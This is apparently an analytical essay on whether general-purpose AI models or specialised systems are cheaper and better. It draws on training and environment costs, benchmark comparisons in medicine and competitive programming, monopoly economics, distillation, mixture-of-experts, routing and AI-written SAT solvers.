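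This score is close to a direct test for economies of scope. Two separate models would also train on 84 billion tokens between them, so a shared model that matches both after 63 billion saves a quarter of the training. If it needs 100 billion, separate training takes fewer tokens. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese benefited from being trained together, whereas Urdu and Pashto showed marked interference with every other language in the comparison. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with a shared writing system and −0.39 for pairs without one. At the 2 billion weights used for this comparison, the average pair of languages therefore needed fewer tokens when trained separately.

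Longpre and colleagues held the training text at 25 billion tokens and compared multilingual models with single-language models of the same size. Adding languages increased the error, but less so in larger models. A developer can therefore reduce interference by training a larger model, which raises F.

It is unsettled how much larger a model has to be to represent more languages well. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 10 languages to 100 would require the same added capacity as going from 100 to 1,000. But the paper also reports the curse of multilinguality in actual models and does not explain why they differ from the theory. The proof covers only how a model arranges its internal representations of languages, which is part of what a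 model has to learn.

When tasks interfere, s being greater than a is not enough to justify adding a task. The developer also has to count the damage to other tasks, or the cost of the extra capacity that would prevent it. In the worked example, adding one more task saves 49, so the task belongs in a separate model if keeping the others at their previous quality costs more than 49. The interference parameter in Mintz's three-product example plays the same role.

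### The generalist-advantage theorem

A general model with unlimited capacity need not give up any quality. Dalla Riva (2026) proves a version of this claim, which he calls the "generalist advantage", in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*.

The proof concerns a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. Some of this error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The excess loss is the part that arises because the model treats two situations as the same when they call for different predictions. Let Δ_t be the excess loss on task t and Δ_D the excess loss on an equal mixture of all the tasks. The first part of the theorem is then:

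if Δ_D = 0, then Δ_t = 0 for every task t

Excess loss cannot be negative, so if the total is zero, the excess loss on every task is zero. A generalist that meets the condition therefore performs as well on each task as the best possible specialist for that task.

The second part concerns specialists working outside their speciality. Suppose one hospital system predicts how many beds the wards will need, and another recommends antibiotics. If two infections lead to stays of the same length but need different drugs, the bed system can treat them as identical, while the antibiotic system has to distinguish them. A specialist trained only on beds may never learn to tell them apart, in which case it has a positive excess loss on the antibiotic task. The generalist does strictly better on any workload that includes such cases.

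The theorem applies only if the generalist has reached zero excess loss on the mixture. Dalla Riva shows that when no available type of model can make all the necessary distinctions, some excess loss is inevitable, and the theorem then doesn't rank generalists and specialists. The multilingual models that predicted a language less well than a single-language model of the same size had not reached zero excess loss. Coming close to zero gives no guarantee either, because the average excess over a hundred tasks can be small even if the excess on one task is large.

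The theorem also assumes that the same frozen weights serve every task. Fine-tuning a separate copy for each task breaks that assumption, and fine-tuning is a large part of the cost. Dalla Riva tested the underlying theory on very small models, trained on texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in several languages, and says he does not aim to model frontier systems. The result removes the objection that breadth must always reduce quality, but it does not show how much a model large enough to satisfy the condition would cost.

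### The cost of practice

If a skill does not transfer, the developer has to train it directly. For reinforcement learning, somebody has to build exercises for the model to practise in a setting called an environment, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program. Each exercise gives the model an instruction, such as to make a table of revenue by region, and a program marks the result.

Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, gathered prices from 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that sell environments. Most exercises cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software exercises cost as much as $20,000. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a product such as Slack could cost about $300,000. They also cite an estimate by Mechanize, which sells environments, that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for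 each exercise during training.

These prices give a rough idea of a. Suppose a line of work needs one $300,000 environment and 500 exercises at $1,000 each, plus computing. The total is $2 million, close to the $1 million assumed in the worked example, and the break-even point stays at 21 tasks. With 5,000 exercises, the total is about $17 million, the break-even point rises to 31 tasks, and S for 100 tasks falls from about 3.5 to 0.85. The number of exercises is hypothetical in both cases, and transfer would change it. If practice on one accounting program halved the exercises needed for the next, a would fall by nearly half.

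If a specialist has to buy the same exercises, their cost has the same effect as the installation costs that every buyer pays. The saving on 100 tasks returns to 3,900, but S recovers only to about 1.4. A specialist may be able to avoid buying the exercises, for instance by writing an ordinary program with fixed rules.

Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. IEEE Spectrum describes the laboratories as investing billions. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC, an investor, estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year, and predicted that the laboratories' spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave Anthropic below $500 million. The two Anthropic figures do not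 strictly contradict each other, because the $1 billion was a budget under discussion.

Computing still costs far more than environments. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. A billion dollars spent on environments would be about a twentieth of that.

Part of the spending on environments belongs in F. Mathematics and coding exercises may improve reasoning that many tasks use, and one copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of exercises. But demand has been moving towards office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records in a particular program. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics exercises are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. If office exercises transfer no better, a will make up more of each new model's cost.

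Specialists can also buy from the same suppliers. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared access. A developer that wants to keep rivals from training on the same environments has to pay that higher price for every line of work it wants to protect.

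## General and specialised systems compared on the same tasks

The break-even formula compares costs on the assumption that both kinds of system do the job equally well. If a specialised system does it much better, buyers may choose it even at a higher price. A fair test would keep the date, training budget, starting model, tools and marking method the same for both.

Few published comparisons come close to isolating the effect of specialised training. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most of the medical language models scored no higher than several general-purpose ones. According to the paper, this is not evidence against medical training, because the models also differed in generation, scale of training and overall ability.

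Comparisons of general and medical models can produce opposite results within months. In May 2024, *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reported that GPT-4 beat all the other language models tested, including medical ones, on every dataset. By August, *Med42-v2* (2024) had reported that a medical model with 70 billion parameters beat GPT-4 on every dataset in a different set of tests. The medical model's own developers reported the second result, and they had built it from Llama 3, a newer model than the Llama 2 family in the earlier comparison.

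For the cost argument, what matters most is whether a specialist was trained from random weights or fine-tuned from a general-purpose model. The first is an alternative to shared training, while the second depends on it. If a fine-tuned model outperforms the model it came from, the adaptation was useful, but the result is not evidence against sharing the training.

Adaptation does seem to help when a specialised model is compared with its own base model. *Medmarks* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they were adapted from and finds gains on most of its datasets. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, which Google adapted from its general Gemma 3 models, scored only slightly below them on general tests and beat much larger general models on medical images.

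An adapted model can beat its own base model and still lose to a newer or larger general model. *BRIDGE* (2025) compared 95 models on text from real clinical practice and found no overall advantage for medical models. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma had the highest average score among the medical models and ranked 14th overall.

### Finance and medicine in 2023

Specialist models trained on text from their own field were still competitive in early 2023. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models with only 345 million parameters did substantially better than general models adapted by prompting. The comparison was uneven, because the clinical models had been fine-tuned for each task and the general models were given only instructions and examples. But the paper also found that pretraining on clinical notes let small models match or beat much larger ones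 trained on general text.

Bloomberg, the financial data company, tried the same approach on a larger scale. In March 2023 it announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights trained from scratch on roughly equal parts financial and general text. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, and it soon did better than BloombergGPT on several standard tests of financial question answering and sentiment analysis.

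The two models' training budgets were almost certainly very different, so this comparison can't show that financial text is poor training data. But GPT-4's larger budget is part of the economy of scope, because a bank that uses the model shares the cost of training it with customers in every other industry.

In medicine, the best-known comparison that year was between two systems built on general models. Google had fine-tuned PaLM into Med-PaLM, and Microsoft researchers responded with Medprompt, a way of prompting GPT-4. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes how Medprompt chose relevant worked examples for each question, had the model write out its reasoning, and combined several answers after shuffling the multiple-choice options. Medprompt matched or exceeded specialised medical fine-tuning on standard tests. It reduced spending on further training, but somebody still had to design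 the prompts, and answering each question several times made it more expensive to run.

### A contest system and its successor

OpenAI provided a closer comparison by testing its own systems on competitive programming, in which contestants write programs to solve difficult puzzles within time and memory limits. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes three systems. The first, o1, was a general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI built the second, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) by giving o1 further reinforcement learning on programming problems and adding a hand-built procedure for choosing answers. The third, o3, was the next general-purpose model.

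In the hand-built procedure for o1-ioi, OpenAI split each problem into its scored parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. OpenAI then ran the programs on test inputs that the model had also written, grouped those that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants. For o3, OpenAI generated about 1,000 programs per problem from a single prompt and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation.

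| System | Rating on CodeForces, a contest website | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | not reported |
| o1 with further training on code | 1,807 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 395.64 |

The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points. OpenAI estimates that o1-ioi would have scored 156 points if it had submitted 50 programs at random, 57 fewer than it scored with its selection procedure. The o3 model had learned to do some of this checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple program for the same problem and compared the outputs.

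Specialisation raised o1's CodeForces rating by 541 points, about half the gap between o1 and o3, but the next general model made the specialised system obsolete within months. A company that pays for this kind of adaptation may have to recover the money before the next model arrives.

The comparison does not show how well a contest specialist trained with as much computing as o3 would have done. OpenAI used much more computing to train o3 than o1, and the o3 model tested on the IOI problems had newer training data, although that data ended before the contest. The comparison also does not test a specialist trained from scratch, because o1-ioi was built on a general model.

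### Clinical tools in 2026

In June 2026, two studies reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, a chatbot for physicians that draws on medical literature. Its maker estimates that 40% of physicians use it, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news report on the dispute.

The first study, published in *Nature Medicine* by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, compared two specialised products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The gap was wider on HealthBench, a public set of realistic medical conversations, where the general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0% and the specialised products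 62.6% and 61.3%.

Three AI models marked those answers. Peer reviewers objected that general models had seen the benchmark answers in training, which could bias the marking in their favour. Oermann and colleagues then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, and three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each answer without knowing its source. The general models again did better. Spichak reports that two outside experts found this part of the study the most convincing.

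OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had earlier asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann said the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. They took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence and collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, with web search on for the general models. Then 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written them.

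Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence's largest lead, +38.8, was on the quality of its sources. It also came first among physicians who had no OpenEvidence account, though by a smaller margin.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. The researchers, who had no affiliation with the company, agreed on the plan for collecting data and analysed the results. Of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed, 1.2% completed the evaluation. The general models received little medical prompting, so they may be capable of better results than the test showed.

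The source of the questions may explain some of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues point out that Oermann's team drew its questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, so in each study the side that did better was the one whose users had supplied the questions. Physicians may send different kinds of questions to different tools, and developers use the questions they receive to improve their products.

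The choice of marker probably affects the results too. OpenEvidence had trailed by at least 14 points on HealthBench in the other study, but it led when Feng and colleagues repeated their test on 187 HealthBench questions, though by a smaller margin than in their original test. The two studies used different markers, as well as different model versions and samples of questions. Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings were on average slightly opposed to the physicians'.

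Some physicians use both kinds of tool. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre and was not involved in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

Neither result settles whether medical systems need specialised pretraining. The physicians compared finished products, which can gain an advantage from their choice of sources, search system or answer layout. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users. Most work of that kind could be done on top of a general model.

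### Proteins, weather and chess

The best-known successes of narrow AI come from other kinds of work. AlphaFold, which DeepMind published in 2021, was designed and trained specifically to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and it set a new standard of accuracy. GraphCast, a weather model from the same laboratory, was trained on about four decades of weather records and in 2023 beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures in its test. Chess programs have long been far stronger than any human player.

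These systems beat older protein methods, a physical simulation and human beings. The results show how good a narrow system can be, but they don't compare one directly with a general-purpose model, so we can't use them to measure the specialists' lead over such a model in 2026.

The three tasks have features that should favour a specialist. The aim is fixed and easy to score. Data are plentiful, either from public scientific records or, in chess, from games a program can play against itself at almost no cost beyond computing. The data are also not ordinary prose. A model that has read millions of web pages has learned little about the pressure at a given point in the atmosphere, so its pretraining would save a developer few training examples. In the cost model, a is then not much below s, so such tasks contribute little towards recovering F.

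General-purpose models can outperform specialised systems even on tasks where answers can be scored exactly, such as competitive programming and chip design. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) had AI systems arrange the calculations of an image-recognition network on a specialised chip. They scored each arrangement by energy multiplied by time, where lower is better. DOSA, a search method built for this problem, averaged 80.2, while a single agent running on Gemma-4-31B, a general-purpose model, averaged 43.1. Like contest programs, these arrangements can be written as text, which may be why a language model can do well at them.

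Specialised systems have also outperformed general ones on some text-only tasks. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic*, GPT-4 scored 71.3 on BC5-Disease, a test of finding disease names in medical text, while the best specialised result was 90.0. Such tasks have strict rules about what counts as a correct label, and a system trained on thousands of labelled examples applies them more accurately than one given a short instruction. The result dates from 2024, though, and a developer could also fine-tune a general model on those examples.

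### The argument for specialisation

The broadest recent case for specialists is *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, co-written by Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. The paper argues that humans seem general to themselves because they cannot see the tasks they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is the greatest chess player in history by human standards, yet an ordinary computer can beat him. The argument may well be right, but it has little bearing on what companies build, because their customers mostly want to automate work that people already do. A model that covered only that work would still be general enough to spread F over thousands of tasks.

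The paper then appeals to Wolpert and Macready's 1997 "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which, roughly, no single method of learning or search works best on every possible problem. The theorem covers all problems that can be stated, including vast numbers with no recognisable pattern. Commercial tasks are a tiny and much more orderly subset. Contracts, invoices and computer programs all use language, and most also use arithmetic or logic, so one method can be good at all of them without being good at every possible problem.

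With equal budgets, a system that concentrates on one task would plausibly improve more at that task than a system that spreads its training over many. The gains of medical models over their own base models are consistent with this. But companies don't give the two kinds of system equal budgets. In the worked example, the general model has 1,000 to spend on training because 100 tasks share the cost, while each specialist has 50. The general model could spend much of its budget on skills irrelevant to a given task and still get more useful training for that task than a specialist. Some of the training also serves many tasks at once, so dividing the budget by the number of tasks understates what each one gets.

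The paper's next reason for scepticism is that tasks can interfere with one another, as experiments on languages and robots have found. The effect on finished products varies. It was small in MedGemma, which lost only a little general ability when it gained its medical skill.

The paper also points out that planning becomes intractable in the worst case when an agent must handle arbitrary situations, whereas a specialised agent can exploit restrictions on its goals and surroundings. However, a developer can impose many of those restrictions after training, as a shop does when it limits its assistant to questions about deliveries.

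The paper's main example is AlphaFold, which it uses to argue that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. Those two tasks make a good case for separate systems because they have almost nothing in common, whereas drafting a contract and summarising one are far more alike. The paper also allows that a general system might match AlphaFold if it developed specialised parts internally. This makes the argument for separate systems hard to test, since any general model that outperformed a specialist could be said to have specialised internally.

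The final analogy is drawn from biology and business. A generalist organism never has the ideal traits for any one environment, and markets eliminate firms that fall below the required standard of performance. But such a standard favours whatever meets it at an acceptable cost, even if something else performs better. The paper itself lists excessive cost, unreliability and inaccuracy among the reasons buyers would neglect a model.

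The paper proposes "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in place of general intelligence and measures it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. In its account, such systems would acquire generic knowledge from unlabelled data and then specialise. The paper rejects the idea that one model or architecture should do everything. Acquiring generic knowledge that many specialised systems reuse is a shared training cost, and fast learning corresponds to a low value of a. A company that followed this advice might sell a hundred narrow products, but it would have a strong reason to build them on the same pretraining.

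### Specialists in an artificial market

Qi and colleagues made specialists compete with a generalist. In their artificial economy, each agent is a set of written instructions for a language model. At every step, the agents whose instructions fit the situation bid for the right to act, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward from the task. Agents that run out of money are removed. The richest produce altered copies of their instructions, and revised versions of failed agents fill the remaining places.

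In one test, Qi and colleagues had agents answer questions about companies' financial filings. Each specialist could use one of four tools, such as web search or a search of official filings. They then added a generalist that could use all four. The number of generalist agents rose briefly around the eleventh and twelfth training tasks, then fell back to one, while the filing-search and web-search specialists grew to between five and eight agents each.

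The filing specialist's instructions had become precise about a few common errors, such as using the wrong fiscal year or mistaking one division's figure for the company total. The generalist's instructions had filled up with broad advice to break questions down, check every source and keep definitions consistent. Qi and colleagues conclude that the generalist lost auctions because its instructions had to cover too many duties.

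Dividing the work among specialists seems to have helped on these questions. The full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with every tool. The evidence from mathematics is weaker because the reported 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent, came from the best run, and the average was 43.9%.

These results are a reason to divide work among narrow agents after training, but they are not evidence for training separate models. All the agents in a given experiment used the same frozen model and differed only in their instructions, tools and bids. The specialists were therefore adapted versions of a general model, so a was close to the cost of writing a page of text, and no agent had to earn back the cost of pretraining. If each specialist had needed its own model, it would have started with a large debt, and the outcome might have been different.

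### Best, or good enough

A specialist can be the best system for a task and still lose buyers to a general model. Once a general model exists, a new specialist is worth building only if buyers value its better performance at more than the extra cost, s − a, which is 49 in the worked example.

If specialists would do all 100 tasks better, but the improvement is worth only 10 per task, replacing the general model gains 1,000 in quality and adds 3,900 in cost. If the improvement is instead worth 200 on each of five tasks, building specialists for those five gains 1,000 in quality and raises the total cost from 1,100 to 1,345. The best arrangement is then five specialists and a general model for the other 95 tasks.

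The gain from specialising also depends on how long the lead lasts. If the 200 comes from four years of better performance at 50 a year, and a new general model closes the gap after one year, the specialist has gained only 50 for an extra cost of 49. The fate of o1-ioi suggests that this is a danger for specialists working in text and code. The danger is probably smaller where general training transfers poorly.

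OpenEvidence was the clear winner in the clinical comparison, but physicians rated it more accurate than Claude in 38.1% of their direct comparisons and rated Claude's answer equal or better in the other 61.9%. A hospital that already pays for a general model might reasonably use it as a cheaper substitute on much of its routine work, especially if a physician checks the output. It would have less reason to do so if the remaining errors were dangerous and hard to spot.

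Many buyers can tolerate some errors because they employ people to handle the cases a system gets wrong, as Li and colleagues assumed in their model of visual work. For such tasks, a developer of general models only needs to reach the standard at which buyers stop paying for further improvement, and then charge less than the specialist must charge to recover s, even if the best specialist performs better. A drug company that needs an accurate protein structure may have no use for a cheaper model that gets the shape wrong, so the specialist keeps that market.

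## Running costs and the return of specialised models

Running a model costs money with every use, and a large general model can cost more per use than a task requires. To produce each token, the chips must read every weight used in the calculation from memory. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) uses this memory traffic as the basic unit of cost for generating text. When a general model of conventional design sorts hospital referrals, the chips also read the weights that store tax law and French poetry, which the task does not need.

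A specialised system that is cheaper to run can therefore repay a higher development cost if people use it enough. Suppose the general model already exists, so F plays no part in the choice. Let r_G be the cost of one use of the general model, r_S the cost of one use of the specialised system, and u the number of uses. Serving one task then costs:

general model: a + u × r_G

specialised system: s + u × r_S

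The specialised system is cheaper when:

u > (s − a) / (r_G − r_S)

In the worked example, a is $1 million and s is $50 million. If each use costs $0.010 on the general model and $0.001 on the specialised system, a specialised system built from scratch breaks even after $49 million / $0.009, or about 5.4 billion uses. One derived from an existing general model might cost only $2 million to build. It would break even after $1 million / $0.009, or about 111 million uses.

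At a million uses a day, the derived system repays its extra cost in less than four months, while the one built from scratch takes nearly 15 years. Few AI systems last that long. Both thresholds also rise if the general model becomes cheaper to run:

| Cost per use of the general model (hypothetical) | Specialist built from scratch for $50 million | Specialist derived for $2 million |
|---|---|---|
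| $0.010 | 5.4 billion uses | 111 million uses |
| $0.004 | 16.3 billion uses | 333 million uses |
| $0.002 | 49 billion uses | 1 billion uses |
| $0.001 | never pays | never pays |

A small model is not always cheap to use. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of producing a million tokens on identical chips ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending largely on how busy the chips were. That range is wider than the tenfold difference in the example. A general model that serves many kinds of customer is easier to keep busy than a referral sorter that is idle at night, so sharing a model can reduce running costs as well as training costs. A specialised model avoids the cost of idle chips if it is small enough to run on a computer the buyer already owns.

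### Losing the busiest tasks

Buyers compare the cost of a specialist with the general model's price, which has to cover training as well as running. In the worked example, training the general model and adapting it to 100 tasks costs $1,100 million. Suppose customers use it 110 billion times before it becomes obsolete, and the developer charges everyone the same price and makes no profit. The price is then $0.020 per use, half for running and half for training and adaptation. At that price, a buyer saves $0.019 per use by switching to a specialist, so a $50 million specialist recovers its cost after about 2.6 billion uses instead of 5.4 billion.

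Between those two figures, switching saves the buyer money but raises the total cost of doing the work. A buyer with 4 billion uses would pay $80 million for the general model and $54 million for a specialist, a saving of $26 million. But the developer has already adapted its general model and could serve this buyer for $40 million, so the switch raises the total cost by $14 million.

Each task that moves to a specialised model also leaves fewer uses over which to recover the cost of the shared training. Suppose five tasks account for half of all uses, at 11 billion each. If all five leave, the developer has to recover the same $1,100 million from the remaining 55 billion uses, and its price rises to $0.030 per use. A specialist built from scratch then pays for itself after 1.7 billion uses, and one derived for $2 million does so after 69 million.

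Economists studied this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, with telephone networks as a leading case. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several firms could. Panzar and Willig (1977), in *Free Entry and the Sustainability of Natural Monopoly*, showed that a regulated natural monopoly may be vulnerable to entry even if it produces efficiently, earns no economic profit and faces rivals with nothing new to offer. They called such a monopoly unsustainable. Strong substitution between products and economies of scale in a single product both make a monopoly more likely to be unsustainable. A specialised AI system has such economies of scale, because the buyer spreads s over all the uses of one task.

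The American telephone system had a similar weakness. High long-distance charges helped to pay for cheap home lines, so the long-distance market attracted newcomers that had no home lines to support. Marvel (1987), in *Organization and Competition in Telecommunications*, describes the fear that entrants would take the most profitable parts of the market and leave a less efficient system behind, but thinks freer contracts could prevent much of the damage. For example, a supplier could combine a fixed fee with a low charge per use, or offer better terms to customers who sign for several years.

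An AI developer can do the same. If it offers the buyer with 4 billion uses a price of $0.013, the buyer pays $52 million, which is less than a specialist would cost, and the developer still has $12 million left towards F after running costs. It cannot keep the tasks with 11 billion uses this way. Running the general model for one of them costs $110 million, whereas building and running a specialist costs $61 million, so the developer's best response is to build the specialist itself.

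Baumol and Willig (1981) showed in *Fixed Costs, Sunk Costs, Entry Barriers, and Sustainability of Monopoly* that if fixed costs are large enough, a natural monopolist can always find prices that protect it from entry. A training cost of $1 billion may well deter a rival from building another general model, but it gives much less protection against a company that starts from another developer's weights and spends $2 million.

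The developer can also earn money from such a company. Marvel points out that economies of scope do not require a single firm, since separate firms can share an expensive input by contract. For example, a developer could license its weights to specialists. But once the developer has paid for training, a customer can hold out for a price that covers the cost of use but not the investment. A developer that expects this will invest too little unless customers sign enforceable contracts before training begins.

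### Distillation and open weights

A company can make a model cheaper to run, or avoid paying to train one, in several ways, most of which start with a general model.

In distillation, a company uses a large model, called the teacher, to train a smaller one, called the student. It collects inputs typical of the task, such as 500,000 referral letters, and runs them through the teacher. It then trains the student to reproduce the teacher's answers or, if it has access to them, the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The student can come close to the teacher's performance on that task but may be poor at everything else.

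The saving comes from the student's lower running cost. Someone still has to have paid to develop the teacher, but its answers are cheap. At the hypothetical price of $0.020 per use, a million of them cost $20,000, so most of a $2 million budget would go on choosing inputs, training the student and testing it.

Distillation can also copy a wide range of skills. Matsuoka estimates that applying distillation and reinforcement learning to an open model can reproduce the abilities of the previous generation of leading models for tens of millions of dollars today, and that this cost will fall towards $5 million by 2030. He expects the cost of a leading training run to rise over the same period from about $1.5 billion to $18 billion, or to $38 billion if memory chips remain scarce. These projections rest on assumed growth rates, but if they are roughly right, copying the previous generation of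 general models will become much cheaper relative to training the current one.

Fine-tuning an open-weight model, one whose weights another developer has published, lets the company avoid paying F. Each use still costs about as much as it did with the original model, because fine-tuning does not normally change the number of weights. To reduce running costs as well, the company has to start from a small model or distil the result into one.

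In the polemical preprint *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) concludes from the spread of open weights that pretraining gives a company no lasting advantage. That may be true of any particular model once a good free substitute exists. But if no developer can recover the cost of pretraining, someone else has to pay for the next free model, such as a government or a company that sells chips or computing. Matsuoka expects the leading closed models to stay technically ahead and perhaps profitable, with a minority of users paying for their development.

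### Mixture-of-experts and routing

A developer can also reduce the cost of running a general model without making it less general. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts. For each token, a small component of the network selects a few experts, and the model uses only those. The experts are trained together as parts of one network, and they need not correspond to subjects such as law or medicine.

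GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026, has 744 billion weights and uses 40 billion of them for each token, according to Matsuoka. DeepSeek-V3, which Grogan discusses, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. Both models have the storage capacity of a very large network but do only about a twentieth of the calculation per token that using all their weights would require.

The saving in memory is smaller because the chips normally have to hold every expert in case the model selects it. Matsuoka calculates that a model of GLM-5.2's size needs about 750 gigabytes for its weights alone, which takes roughly ten of Nvidia's older H100 chips or three of its newer GB300s. A small specialist might fit on one chip. Mixture-of-experts therefore narrows the gap in running cost but doesn't close it. If it reduced the general model's cost from $0.010 to $0.004 per use, a specialist would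 need three times as many uses to pay for itself.

Routing divides queries among separate models. A small program estimates how hard each query is, or what it is about, and sends it to the cheapest model likely to answer it well. If the router costs $0.0002 per query and sends 80% of queries to a model that costs $0.001 and 20% to one that costs $0.010, the average cost is $0.003, which is 70% less than using the larger model for every query. Alternatively, the small model answers every query first, and a query goes to the larger model only if the answer fails a check. Either design can return a poor answer, because the router may mistake a hard query for an easy one and the check may miss an error.

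Routing also diverts business from the general model one query at a time. If the large model in the worked example kept only a fifth of its 110 billion uses, its developer would have to charge $0.060 per use instead of $0.020 to recover its costs. Matsuoka considers two possible effects on actual prices. Competition from cheap models may lower the price of the best ones, or contracts, legal compliance and the difficulty of switching may keep it high. Higher prices would help the developer recover its training cost, but they would also give buyers a stronger reason to route queries elsewhere.

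### Proposals for many small models

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Nvidia, argued in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that small models should handle most of the tasks in AI agents. An agent is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out a series of steps, often by operating other software. Many of those steps are repetitive, such as choosing a tool or filling in a form in a fixed format. According to the paper, running a model with 7 billion weights costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion.

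Belcak and colleagues propose recording an agent's calls to a large model, sorting them into groups, and fine-tuning a small model for each common group. The large model handles the remaining calls. They estimated that small models could take over between 40% and 70% of the calls in three open-source agents, but did not test this by making the replacements. A company using this method would pay for the large model to handle the common calls only until it had collected enough examples to train the small models.

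Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose replacing the single large model. They argue that running models now consumes more energy than training them, and that language models reason well only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have precise rules and definitions. For other fields, they would first build an explicit structure, such as a graph of medical facts and the relations between them, then use it to generate exercises for training a small model.

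A user's question would then go to a small general-purpose model that coordinates the specialised ones. If the question were about evaluating a new drug, the coordinator might divide it between a legal model and a biochemistry model, which would reconcile their findings. An organisation could replace one specialised model without retraining the others, and some of the models could run on phones.

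Belova and colleagues expect this arrangement to use orders of magnitude less energy per query. The saving depends on how many model calls each query needs. If each call costs $0.001 and one use of the general model costs $0.01, a question that takes ten calls costs the same either way. The coordinator also needs enough general capability to identify the legal side of a drug question and to detect when two specialist models misinterpret each other's output.

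Under the scheme, the specialists could still share the cost of pretraining if they all started from the same small model.

Evidence of how widely companies have adopted such systems is limited. Matsuoka reports that routing systems now send most tokens to the cheapest adequate model, and treats 10–20% as a plausible share for tokens sold at premium prices. He also reports that companies began trying to use fewer tokens, rather than more, in the second quarter of 2026. But the cheap models are often general-purpose too. GLM-5.2 isn't specialised in any one task, and according to Matsuoka it costs about a sixth as much to use as leading closed models. AI providers' figures also leave out models that companies run on their own machines, so public statistics probably miss many specialised systems.

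### Specialists written by AI

A general model can also write a specialised program that contains no neural network. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) tested this on the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT). A SAT formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and a solver has to find values that make the formula true or prove that none exist. Engineers translate many practical problems into this form, including checking circuit designs and finding compatible versions of software packages.

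Formulas from different sources have different structures, but most users rely on the same few general-purpose solvers. Green and colleagues took 189 families of formulas from a public database, each family sharing an origin. For each family, they gave 80% of the formulas to a coding agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it to write a fast solver from scratch. The agent could submit up to ten versions and see how each performed. The researchers kept the other 20% for the final test.

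The solvers mostly used known methods, but ones suited to the family of formulas. One detected that its formulas described the placing of rooks on a chessboard. It proved them impossible to satisfy by counting, since they required more rooks than the rows could hold. A general solver would search for a solution without detecting this structure.

A run took an average of an hour and a half and cost $37. For each family, the researchers ran the agent three times, with a different proof format each time, and chose the solver that did best on the training formulas. They compared it with the best of four recent competition winners, using a score that combines running time with a penalty for unsolved formulas. The chosen solvers scored 12 times better on average, or 5 times better after including the time to check the answers. The improvement was 4.4 times when averaged over all the runs instead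 of only the best of each three.

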